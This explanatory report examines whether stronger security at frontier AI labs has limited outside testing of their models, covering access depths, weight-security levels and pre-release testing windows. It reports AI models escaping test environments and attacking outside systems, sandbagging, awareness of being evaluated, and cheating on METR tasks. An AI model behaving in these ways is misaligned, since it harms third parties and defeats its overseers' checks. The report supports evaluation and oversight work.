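# Has tighter security at frontier AI labs narrowed outside scrutiny of their models?

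## What counts as outside scrutiny, and how could security narrow it?

External evaluation of an AI model is testing by people who do not work for the company that built it. This report covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, from developers (also called labs) such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Developers test their own models before release and publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's capabilities, risks and testing. Outside testers check that work, which matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, because a developer with a launch date to meet has some reason to test less thoroughly.

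Since 2023 the labs have tightened security around their models. Over the same period, outside testers have complained of short testing windows, shallow access and developers' control over what testers may publish. Whether tighter security explains these complaints depends a good deal on what "security" means.

### Who does the testing

The private testers are mostly small specialist organisations. METR measures how long and difficult a task a model can finish on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the London defence think tank RUSI, describes scheming as a system covertly pursuing misaligned objectives. SecureBio tests whether models can provide information that would help someone cause a biological disaster.

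Governments have their own testers. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on matters such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime. "Security" in the name therefore refers to what a model might do to the country, not to how well a lab guards the model.

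The American counterpart has had three names. President Biden's 2023 executive order created it as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. NIST's page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

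Neither institute can compel a lab to give it access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute relies on the labs' goodwill, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes that nobody at the American labs has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The labs can also limit private testers' access or drop them. In both countries, outsiders get roughly the access the developer decides to give, so its reasons for granting or refusing access matter.

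Academic researchers usually have the least access. Most work with the product that any customer can buy, or with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list three problems with testing only the commercial product. Its built-in protections hide what the model can do, limits on the number of queries may leave too few results for sound statistics, and testers find any dangers only after the model is on the market.

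### What a tester can receive

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer. Developers save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training. A tester who examines a checkpoint weeks before launch may see a different version from the one customers use.

Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors that limit what users can get from a model. A pre-mitigation version lacks some or all of them. A helpful-only version follows instructions and has no training to refuse harmful ones. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, give two reasons for wanting one: it shows the upper bound of what the model can do, and comparing it with the ordinary version measures how much the safeguards achieve. If the ordinary version declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester still doesn't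 know whether the model could explain it.

Two other kinds of access help with the same problem. One is access to the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while it reasons, which users often see only as a summary. It can help a tester tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because it refused or held back. The other is fine-tuning access, which lets testers train the model further on their own data. This can bring out harmful behaviour that safety training had hidden but not removed.

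Researchers sort access by depth. The table follows the division in Charnock and colleagues, with an invented finding for each depth.

| Depth | What the tester can do | Example of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs | The model writes working attack code if the request looks like homework |
| Grey-box | See some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word; fine-tune on the tester's own data | The model's refusals vanish after a little extra training, and the answers underneath are correct |
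| White-box | See and alter all the internals; fine-tune towards any objective the tester chooses | Internal signals mark a statement as false while the model asserts it |

Charnock and colleagues count checkpoints, helpful-only models and the raw chain of thought as black-box access, because the tester still sees only the model's outputs. Black-box access therefore need not be superficial. A tester with a helpful-only model and its full reasoning may well learn more about a dangerous capability than one who has word probabilities for the product with its safeguards on. Experts also disagree about where the categories divide. Hurel and colleagues put the raw chain of thought one level deeper, with word probabilities. A developer that reports giving "black-box access" doesn't tell the reader much unless it also says which version of the model testers used and which outputs they could see.

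Even the best black-box testing is limited. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (planted behaviour that a hidden trigger activates).

Besides depth of access, testers need time and information about the model. The testing window runs from a tester's first access to the date when its findings are due or the model comes out. To show why information matters, Bucknall and colleagues cite GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn in a typesetting language, which looked like a feat of reasoning to anyone unaware that the training data might have held many such drawings. Charnock and colleagues combine depth and information in three proposed access levels and treat time as a separate aspect of access. Some questions call for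 a different arrangement. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work, often starts before release, and the person best placed to examine it is an embedded evaluator, a tester who works inside the company with access to some of its internal systems.

### Three things developers call security

*Weight security* keeps outsiders and employees from stealing a model's weights. The research organisation RAND grades it on a five-level scale. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, and governments and labs increasingly treat the weights as a matter of national security. A lab may therefore withhold them even from most of its own staff, and a lab that does so is unlikely to give outsiders access.

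Tighter security most obviously restricts white-box access, but it can also restrict grey-box testing. A model's internal values and word probabilities reveal information about the model, and Charnock and colleagues cite work that used word probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture. A cautious lab could withhold both, which would prevent much of grey-box testing.

The fear has a precedent. In February 2023 Meta distributed its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify the episode as accidental exposure. Giving outsiders a model's files can lead to such a leak, but few testers of closed models now need those files.

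*Containment* means keeping people from misusing a dangerous model and keeping the model from acting outside its test environment. The worry about misuse is old. Charnock and colleagues, for example, imagine a malicious evaluator using a helpful-only model to plan a cyber attack. The worry about what models do on their own became much more concrete in 2026. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models, including one in which an OpenAI model got past its safeguards in training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website.

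A lab that takes this seriously might withhold versions without safeguards, cut test environments off from the internet, or suspend testing while it repairs those environments. These measures would limit the tests that outside scrutiny most needs. A tester has to turn off a model's refusals and give it tools to find out how much damage it could do to a network.

*Confidentiality* keeps trade secrets and unreleased plans from rivals and the public. According to Bucknall and colleagues, a developer may want to hide a model's architecture, training methods, data, and the way it generates answers. OpenAI left the architecture out of its GPT-4 report, citing "the competitive landscape" as one reason. Testers are a particular worry because many work for several labs and could unintentionally carry know-how between them. A developer might therefore tell testers little about training, show them only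 summaries of the model's reasoning, give them access late, and require them to keep what they learn confidential.

Some motives for secrecy are less respectable. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may keep its data private to defend against copyright claims, and may hide which version of a model it has submitted so that it can sell a different one. To outsiders, withholding information for these reasons would look the same as an honest attempt to protect a secret.

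A lab can also have several reasons for withholding the same information. Word probabilities could help someone steal a model and reveal something about its architecture, so a lab might equally withhold them to protect the weights or to keep the design confidential. Details of the safety filters would help people evade them and would also be valuable to competitors.

### A helpful-only model behind an API

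Theft of a model is a different risk from misuse, as one common arrangement shows. A developer lets a tester query a helpful-only model through an application programming interface (API), a connection for sending text to the model and receiving its replies. The model runs on the developer's machines throughout, so the tester never holds the weights and cannot lose or leak them. To steal them, someone would have to break into the developer's servers, and could try that whether or not the tester had access.

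Some risk of theft remains, because a patient adversary can collect a model's answers and train an imitation on them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with its models. In ratings they call indicative, Hurel and colleagues put the risk of model theft at medium for query access, because of distillation, and at high for access to a model's internals. Medium seems too high for a known outside tester, because distillation takes a great many queries and a developer can cap and log one tester's queries far more easily than those of millions of customers.

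The helpful-only model can also be misused without anyone stealing its weights, because anyone with the login can get answers to questions that the public version refuses. Someone at the testing organisation could abuse that access, a thief could take the password, or the developer could forget to close the account when the work ends. Even an honest tester produces transcripts that may contain dangerous instructions, which would do harm if they leaked.

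So a developer that refuses this arrangement by citing weight security has given a poor reason. Containment is a real reason, though precautions such as vetting, logging and expiring accounts can reduce the risk. Developers sometimes accept that risk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that they frequently give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards.

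Deeper access is harder to reconcile with weight security, and a developer that raises this concern has a point. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers while offering some white-box tools through an API or inviting testers onto its premises. But the more internal values a tester sees, the more of the model a skilled adversary could reconstruct, in the worst case down to the weights. Tools exist that would let testers compute on a model's internals without exposing them, though Charnock and colleagues think they must become more efficient and less burdensome before anyone can rely on them at scale.

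### Other reasons for limiting access

Hurel and colleagues assert that developers restrict access out of security concerns. They drew mainly on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, some of them from the labs. Google supported the project. They did not count refused requests or compare the reasons for refusal. Elsewhere in the report, they say only that perceived security risks "may play a significant role". That hypothesis is worth testing, but there are at least three competing explanations.

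Trade secrets are hard to classify because they overlap with confidentiality. If protecting them counts as security, then security is a reason for a large share of the limits on outside scrutiny almost by definition, but if "security" covers only theft and misuse, the same limits are commercial. Both usages are reasonable, but an argument that switches between them is unreliable.

Release schedules can limit outside testing for reasons unrelated to preventing theft. A longer testing window may delay a launch, so a short one suits a developer with a deadline. Developers also keep changing a model up to the last weeks before release, so a tester who starts early may examine a version that never ships.

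Outside tests also use computing capacity that the developer could otherwise sell or use for training, and they take up the time of staff who set up accounts, answer questions and supervise. Security adds to this work, since vetting, logging and secure rooms all need staff, and Charnock and colleagues observe that labs may lack staff with the right experience or the time. A lab could therefore tighten security with no wish to keep anyone out and still admit fewer testers, because each one takes more work.

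### Two senses of narrowing

Access has narrowed in the historical sense if testers get less than they used to. Showing this requires following the same tester and developer from model to model and recording the days of access, the model version, the depth of access and the publication terms each time. Averages across all testers can mislead, because if a lab worked closely with two organisations in 2023 and has since added six more on more limited terms, the average has fallen even though no tester has lost anything. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported some movement towards wider access, with longer testing windows and access to the chain of thought in recent evaluations. However, what testers received was still inconsistent, and they often got days when they wanted weeks.

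In the counterfactual sense, access has narrowed if testers get less than they would have without the security measures. Suppose a tester had three days with a model in 2024 and ten with its successor in 2026, but would have had twenty without a new vetting procedure. The procedure narrowed access in this sense, even though the tester got more time than before. Access can also shrink for reasons unrelated to security. For example, a lab might cut the testing window from ten days to three because a competitor has announced a launch.

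The counterfactual claim, that testers would have had more access without the added security, is much harder to establish because nobody can observe the access they would have had. The strongest evidence would be a dated event in which a lab introduces a particular measure, a particular tester loses access as a result, and nothing else relevant changes. Comparisons between labs are weaker evidence. If the lab with the strictest weight security also gave testers the least access, that would be suggestive, but labs also differ in size, wealth and attitude to outsiders. A developer's own explanation is only modest evidence, because citing security is more comfortable than admitting to being rushed. The explanation is more credible when the security measure fits the limit on access. Fear of weight theft can explain why a tester did not see a model's internals, but it cannot easily explain why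 the same tester had only a few days to send prompts through an API.

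## How much has security at the labs been tightened?

Blaming a security measure for a tester's lost access requires showing that the measure came first. Labs have good reason to be vague about their defences, but Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed enough to establish when they took their main security steps, and RAND has provided a scale for judging those steps.

### Levels defined by the attacker

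*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in. RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts, many of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then asked what it would take to stop each class. A system reaches a given security level (SL) when it can probably stop the matching class of attacker.

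| Level | Attacker it should stop | One measure on RAND's list |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers with no particular target | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
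| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Stored weights sit on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first revision of detailed requirements for that level, appeared only in 2026.

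Most of these measures protect the files and do not affect API testing. RAND assumes labs will keep serving models online, and it counts word probabilities and customer fine-tuning among the services a lab needs to protect.

Some measures from SL3 upwards could affect outsiders. The SL3 list includes a cap on queries from one set of credentials, which could limit the size of a test, and avoiding interactions that bypass monitoring, which could rule out an unmonitored session with a helpful-only model. RAND also wants fewer people to have access to the weights. Some of its experts would have cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A lab that made this cut would be unlikely to give a visiting academic access. The SL4 list includes "preventing third-party access", but this appears among personnel measures such as integrity tests for employees and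 may have nothing to do with model testers.

RAND offers the lists as guidance, so labs cannot earn an SL3 certificate. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4, but added that nobody has stated this publicly. The estimate does not single out Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Hurel and colleagues cite Google's Secure AI Framework as one published approach to managing risk, but a published approach does not show when a lab introduced a particular control. The dated steps below come only from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other three labs may have tightened security earlier, later or less.

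The five levels also cover only the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes parallel levels for the know-how behind a model, which is harder to guard because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal it. The need to keep this know-how confidential could give a lab a reason to keep testers off its premises.

### Keeping the weights in, 2025

Anthropic grades its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL) and requires stronger ones as models become more dangerous. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model needed this level. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights. The security work included more than 100 new controls.

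The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic explains that it works because the weight files are so large. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte per second. A thief who had already broken in would need 23 days to copy them out, which gives the security team that long to notice. Sending a tester a million words of the model's answers, about 6 megabytes, would take six seconds.

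White-box research might run into the same limit. If a model produced 2 megabytes of internal values per token (a word or part of a word), 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would yield 20 terabytes. That is ten times the size of the weights, and exporting it would take about 230 days. Researchers could avoid the problem by running their calculations on the lab's machines, but they would then have to work under the lab's security controls.

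Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected "over time" to reach rates low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. The control therefore began in May 2025 but may not have been effective then.

Other controls govern employees. Anyone who wants access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. These rules would affect outsiders only if they worked much like employees, as an embedded evaluator might. Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security, including audit logs, penetration testing and defences against insiders. A large cloud company can meet this requirement, but a testing group with a dozen staff probably cannot, so the rule nearly rules out any arrangement in which a small tester runs its own copy of a model.

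Anthropic says its ASL-3 standard should stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state-backed groups that use broad, untargeted methods. It explicitly excludes state programmes that single out Anthropic, roughly ten non-state groups with comparable means, and "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. This looks like much of SL3 on RAND's scale, but without protection against the insiders best placed to steal the weights. A lab that kept outside testers away for fear of a targeted operation by a foreign intelligence service would be going further than ASL-3 requires.

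The deployment standard matters more to most testers. Anthropic gave Opus 4 classifiers, models that screen its inputs and outputs, to block help with biological weapons. These would also affect anyone testing for that danger, but the standard allows exemptions. Anthropic can switch off particular filters for an organisation it has an established relationship with, once it has checked the organisation's legitimacy, basic security and record of compliance. A newcomer will find these conditions harder to meet than a tester Anthropic already knows.

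OpenAI's tightening is harder to date, because the main account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times in mid-2025. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces the opening of that article, reports that OpenAI had been strengthening security since 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. One person close to the security team said the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI says the changes are part of a broader investment and not a response to a specific incident. Both accounts could be true if the programme was already under way when DeepSeek released its model.

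The best-known measure is OpenAI's "information tenting", which limits employees to projects for which they have clearance. During the development of o1, codenamed Strawberry, employees could discuss the model only with cleared colleagues. SiliconANGLE (2025) dates that work to 2024, so OpenAI was restricting access to at least one project before DeepSeek's release. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, disconnected some from outside networks altogether and introduced fingerprint scans.

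These measures don't prevent outsiders from sending prompts to a model. But compartments could delay a test of an unreleased model, because the staff arranging it would need clearance before they could discuss the model. The possible delay is an inference from how compartments work, not a reported case.

OpenAI lists access controls, controls on outbound data and insider-risk programmes among its defences in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. It also says it announced additional security controls in June 2025, as its models approached its "High" threshold for biological risk.

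### From theft to escape, 2026

Anthropic began a second, larger round of security hardening in early April 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives three reasons: the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that older monitoring could not handle. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. It cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

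Blocking outbound data by default is a considerable change from slowing it. Ordinary API testing should be unaffected, but someone would have to approve an exception for a new arrangement, such as streaming a model's internal values to a university's computers.

Anthropic later acknowledged that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a third party's test environment. The models were running without cyber safeguards for the test, and a misconfiguration had given them internet access. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed environment, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the agents also penetrated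 OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

The measures that followed were mostly about containment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks while it added isolation, network controls and monitoring. OpenAI also held back one large training run until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on the unreleased Astra model. Anthropic temporarily halted outside cyber tests of pre-release models. It also built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person.

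Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, tests should run in an isolated environment with no internet access. Before starting, testers should have the model try to break out of that environment under close supervision. They should state in each prompt what is off limits and monitor the model throughout.

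These practices could add a good deal of preparation time for a small tester, and they limit realistic tests of attacks over the internet. They should matter much less to someone who checks a model's answers about pathogens, because they concern cyber evaluations that partners run with their own tools. One of the practices may require deeper access, because testers are to monitor the model's thinking as well as its actions, and they can do this properly only if Anthropic shows them enough of that thinking.

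The labs' safety frameworks have widened in a similar way. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a new version of the company's *Preparedness Framework* that April. It requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The safeguards therefore apply in the months before a launch, when outside testers would want to see the model. OpenAI first applied the "Critical" designation in September 2026, to Astra. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had concentrated on stolen weights, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* names sabotage and manipulation of the company's models alongside theft.

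Complaints about short testing windows and shallow access go back to 2023, but the strict controls on test environments arrived only in the summer of 2026. Fear of a model escaping is therefore a poor explanation for earlier limits, such as a short testing window in 2024, though earlier safeguards against misuse could have restricted which versions testers saw.

### Announced and in place

Most of this record rests on the companies' own statements, and the exceptions vary in strength. Anthropic reports that outside auditors examined its initial ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements. It also holds general security certifications, some of which required audits. These are evidence of a functioning security programme, but they don't show that the outbound limits would stop a thief. OpenAI hired the security company SpecterOps to run continuous simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud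 and production systems, according to SecurityWeek. That is a serious test, though the results go first to OpenAI.

The summer's incidents led to a more public kind of check. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that OpenAI had published METR's independent review of its incident and that Anthropic was planning one. Such a review examines one failure after the event and does not audit the defences around the weights.

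Failures provide some of the best evidence of what security was in place. Anthropic deployed its first models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover contractors' chats until April 2026. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress notes that the earliest of the company's escape incidents, also in April 2026, went undetected for about three months. Both cases concern containment, so they do not show that the controls on model weights were equally weak, but they are reason not to assume that a safeguard had full coverage from the day it was announced.

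A later RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security rules found four necessary elements: capable institutions, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The labs have written their own requirements and bought some verification. Because the other elements are missing, the dates in the table are best read as the earliest at which each measure could have affected a tester.

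| Date | Developer | Measure | Kind of security | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to mid-2025 | OpenAI | Project compartments; systems offline by default; fingerprint scans | Weight security and confidentiality | Press reports, partly from unnamed sources |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 limits on outbound data; two-person approval for access to weights | Weight security | Company report; outside audits of the initial design |
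| May 2025 | Anthropic | Classifiers against biological weapons | Containment | Company report; contractor chats not covered until April 2026 |
| From April 2026 | Anthropic | Outbound traffic blocked by default; fewer standing accounts | Weight security | Company report |
| July to August 2026 | OpenAI | Isolation, network controls and monitoring for training | Containment | Company report |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Escape-blocking classifier; practices for outside cyber testers | Containment | Company report |

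## How many days do testers get before release?

Where a developer or tester has published the length of a pre-release test, it usually lasted three to fifteen working days. Few lengths have been published, and they measure different things. Some count the days a tester had access to the model, others count the days the tester's staff spent on the work, and the oldest cover whole testing programmes and don't show how long any one tester had.

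The most complete list of testing periods is Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Chen compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6, which is one of the models on the list, then spot-checked and corrected it. He advises readers who need verified information to consult the original documents. METR's reports confirm two of his entries. METR states that it received GPT-5 four weeks before release, and its published, dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, matches his summary. For most of the other entries, the evidence is Chen's quotations from system cards and testers' reports.

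### The 20-day standard

The usual yardstick is 20 business days, or four weeks, and it comes from two 2025 documents. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July, sets out what its signatories should give evaluators and describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, states that testers often need 20 business days or more for "substantially novel systems".

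Both documents allow exceptions with words such as "most" and "often". A developer that gave testers ten days with a minor update could reasonably claim to have followed either one, but ten days would be harder to defend for a model with new abilities. The standard came too late to bind anyone in 2023 or 2024, so for those years it is useful only as a benchmark for how long testers had.

### The published windows

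The working days below are weekdays from the first day of access to the last day of testing, or to the day before release where the end date is unknown. The count includes public holidays that fall on weekdays, so a few entries are a day or two too high. The GPT-5.6 Sol entry comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

| Model and release | Tester | Published window | Working days | Source |
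|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment from August 2022; length of access not stated | Unknown | Chen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Unnamed outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Unknown | Chen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside experts | Programme ran from early March | About 50 for the programme | Chen |
| o1-mini, 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 9 | Chen |
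| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most work done in one week | About 5 | Chen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | Chen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 | Chen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 10 July; three weeks of work | 20 of access, about 15 of work | Chen; METR |
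| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Prompt-injection testers | Two weeks | 10 | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK institute | Access from 22 September | 5 at most | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research | Under a week | 5 at most | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Access from 4 November; draft report on 14 November | 9 to the draft | METR |
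| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | US centre (CAISI) | One week | 5 | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | US centre (CAISI) | One week | 5 | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint on 24 January; length not stated | 8 at most | Chen |
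| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | Chen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, limited release 26 June 2026, general release in July | Four private red-team organisations | Access from 3 June | 17 to the limited release, 26 to 9 July | OpenAI |

Several entries may overstate the time testers had before release. The long figure for GPT-4o covers a programme in which people tried successive versions of the model, and Chen infers its pre-launch length from the overall dates. An individual tester may have had far less time. Google's testers received a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024, the month Chen gives for its release, so some of their "number of weeks" may have followed the launch. METR published its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, at least five weeks after the model's release, and it is unclear from the sentence Chen quotes whether METR did its week of work before or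 after that release.

The two figures for o3 and o4-mini could both be right if OpenAI counted only the days of testing and METR also counted its days of analysis. The table leaves out Microsoft's red team, which spent several weeks on GPT-5. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, as Chen notes, so it is hardly an outsider.

### Two windows, counted day by day

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The window from 10 July to 6 August was exactly 20 weekdays, which just met the standard in the EU Code. METR's working time was shorter, since it shared preliminary results on 1 August, the 17th weekday, and described the whole evaluation as three weeks of work. Chen could not establish whether METR still had access in the final days before release.

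The British institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model a week later. That left five working days and a weekend for testing, against the 20 working days the Code describes as appropriate. In its system card, Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround". To provide 20 working days, Anthropic would have had to hand over a snapshot by 1 September or delay the launch until 20 October.

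A three-week delay is long for a company that releases models as often as Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 came out eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, so a 20-day testing window would have taken up half that time. Starting earlier would have avoided the delay but increased the risk that testers would examine a version that never shipped.

### Access time is not working time

By the time METR sent OpenAI a draft report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had had access for nine working days, but at most three of those were left for new results after it learned of a possible bug. According to its log, METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was the final one. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent the draft report on 14 November.

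METR also needed answers from OpenAI to interpret its results. It sent questions on 5 November, including whether training might have taught the model to hide its reasoning, and received the most critical answers on 10 November. A tester with a week's access could easily spend half of it waiting for such answers.

Governments, too, may do much less than a week of adversarial testing in a one-week window. The US centre's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming", according to the passage Chen quotes. Anthropic did not specify how the centre spent the other days, and it may have spent them on other tests.

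In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Rate limits, which cap how much text a tester can send and receive in a given period, can further reduce how much testing they can do in that time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that researchers often share a single rate-limited API connection with other testers, so they soon reach its cap and cannot run large evaluations in the time available.

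METR checked 385 runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from two of its main test suites and allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt. If every run had used its full budget, the total would have been about 12.3 billion tokens. At a hypothetical limit of 1 million tokens a minute, one tester would need 8.6 days of continuous use to get through that total. If four testers shared the limit equally and each ran the full workload, they would need 34 days.

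METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, so a tester in a hurry could set a much lower token budget. At 5 million tokens, the same runs would take 1.3 days for one tester and 5.3 days for each of four testers sharing a connection. With four testers, even the smaller budget would use up most of a seven-day window before anyone had studied the results. A developer could ease this time pressure without moving its launch date by giving each tester a separate connection with a higher limit.

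Axios did not name the testers who complained of shorter windows, say how many there were, or identify the developers concerned. The complaints are credible, since the published windows include several of about a week, but they can't show how common the problem is. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers put up with such terms because companies grant access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes short windows and limited API access to this dependence on the companies' goodwill.

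### What a short window prevents

A tester with a finished set of questions can run it on a new model in a few days. A short window mostly prevents work that testers cannot prepare in advance. Charnock and colleagues mention designing tests for the particular model, debugging them and rerunning them.

Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. Apollo therefore had at most eight working days, and Chen reports that, by Apollo's own account, the actual testing window was shorter than the gap between first access and release. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment. According to the system-card passage Chen quotes, it expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop.

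Apollo's later work on GPT-5.6 Sol helps explain why tests for scheming can need so much development. In one test for sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs badly to hide an ability, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples. Across Apollo's alignment tests, the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI relays Apollo's caution that the lower figure could mean the model was less aware of being tested or that its awareness had become harder to detect. Testers need new experiments to distinguish between these possibilities, and they can design them only after seeing how the model behaves.

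Apollo's decision left the public without an independent assessment of whether Opus 4.6 might scheme, but a rushed all-clear would have been worse. The episode doesn't show that 20 days would have been enough. The only estimate in the published passage is "a significant amount of time", which could mean another week or several months.

Short windows also leave testers less time to check their results. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 runs as possible cheating, in which the model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR's staff reviewed them by hand and concluded that 14 were cheating. Counting those as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, so a tester without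 time for this review would have published a figure more than a third too high.

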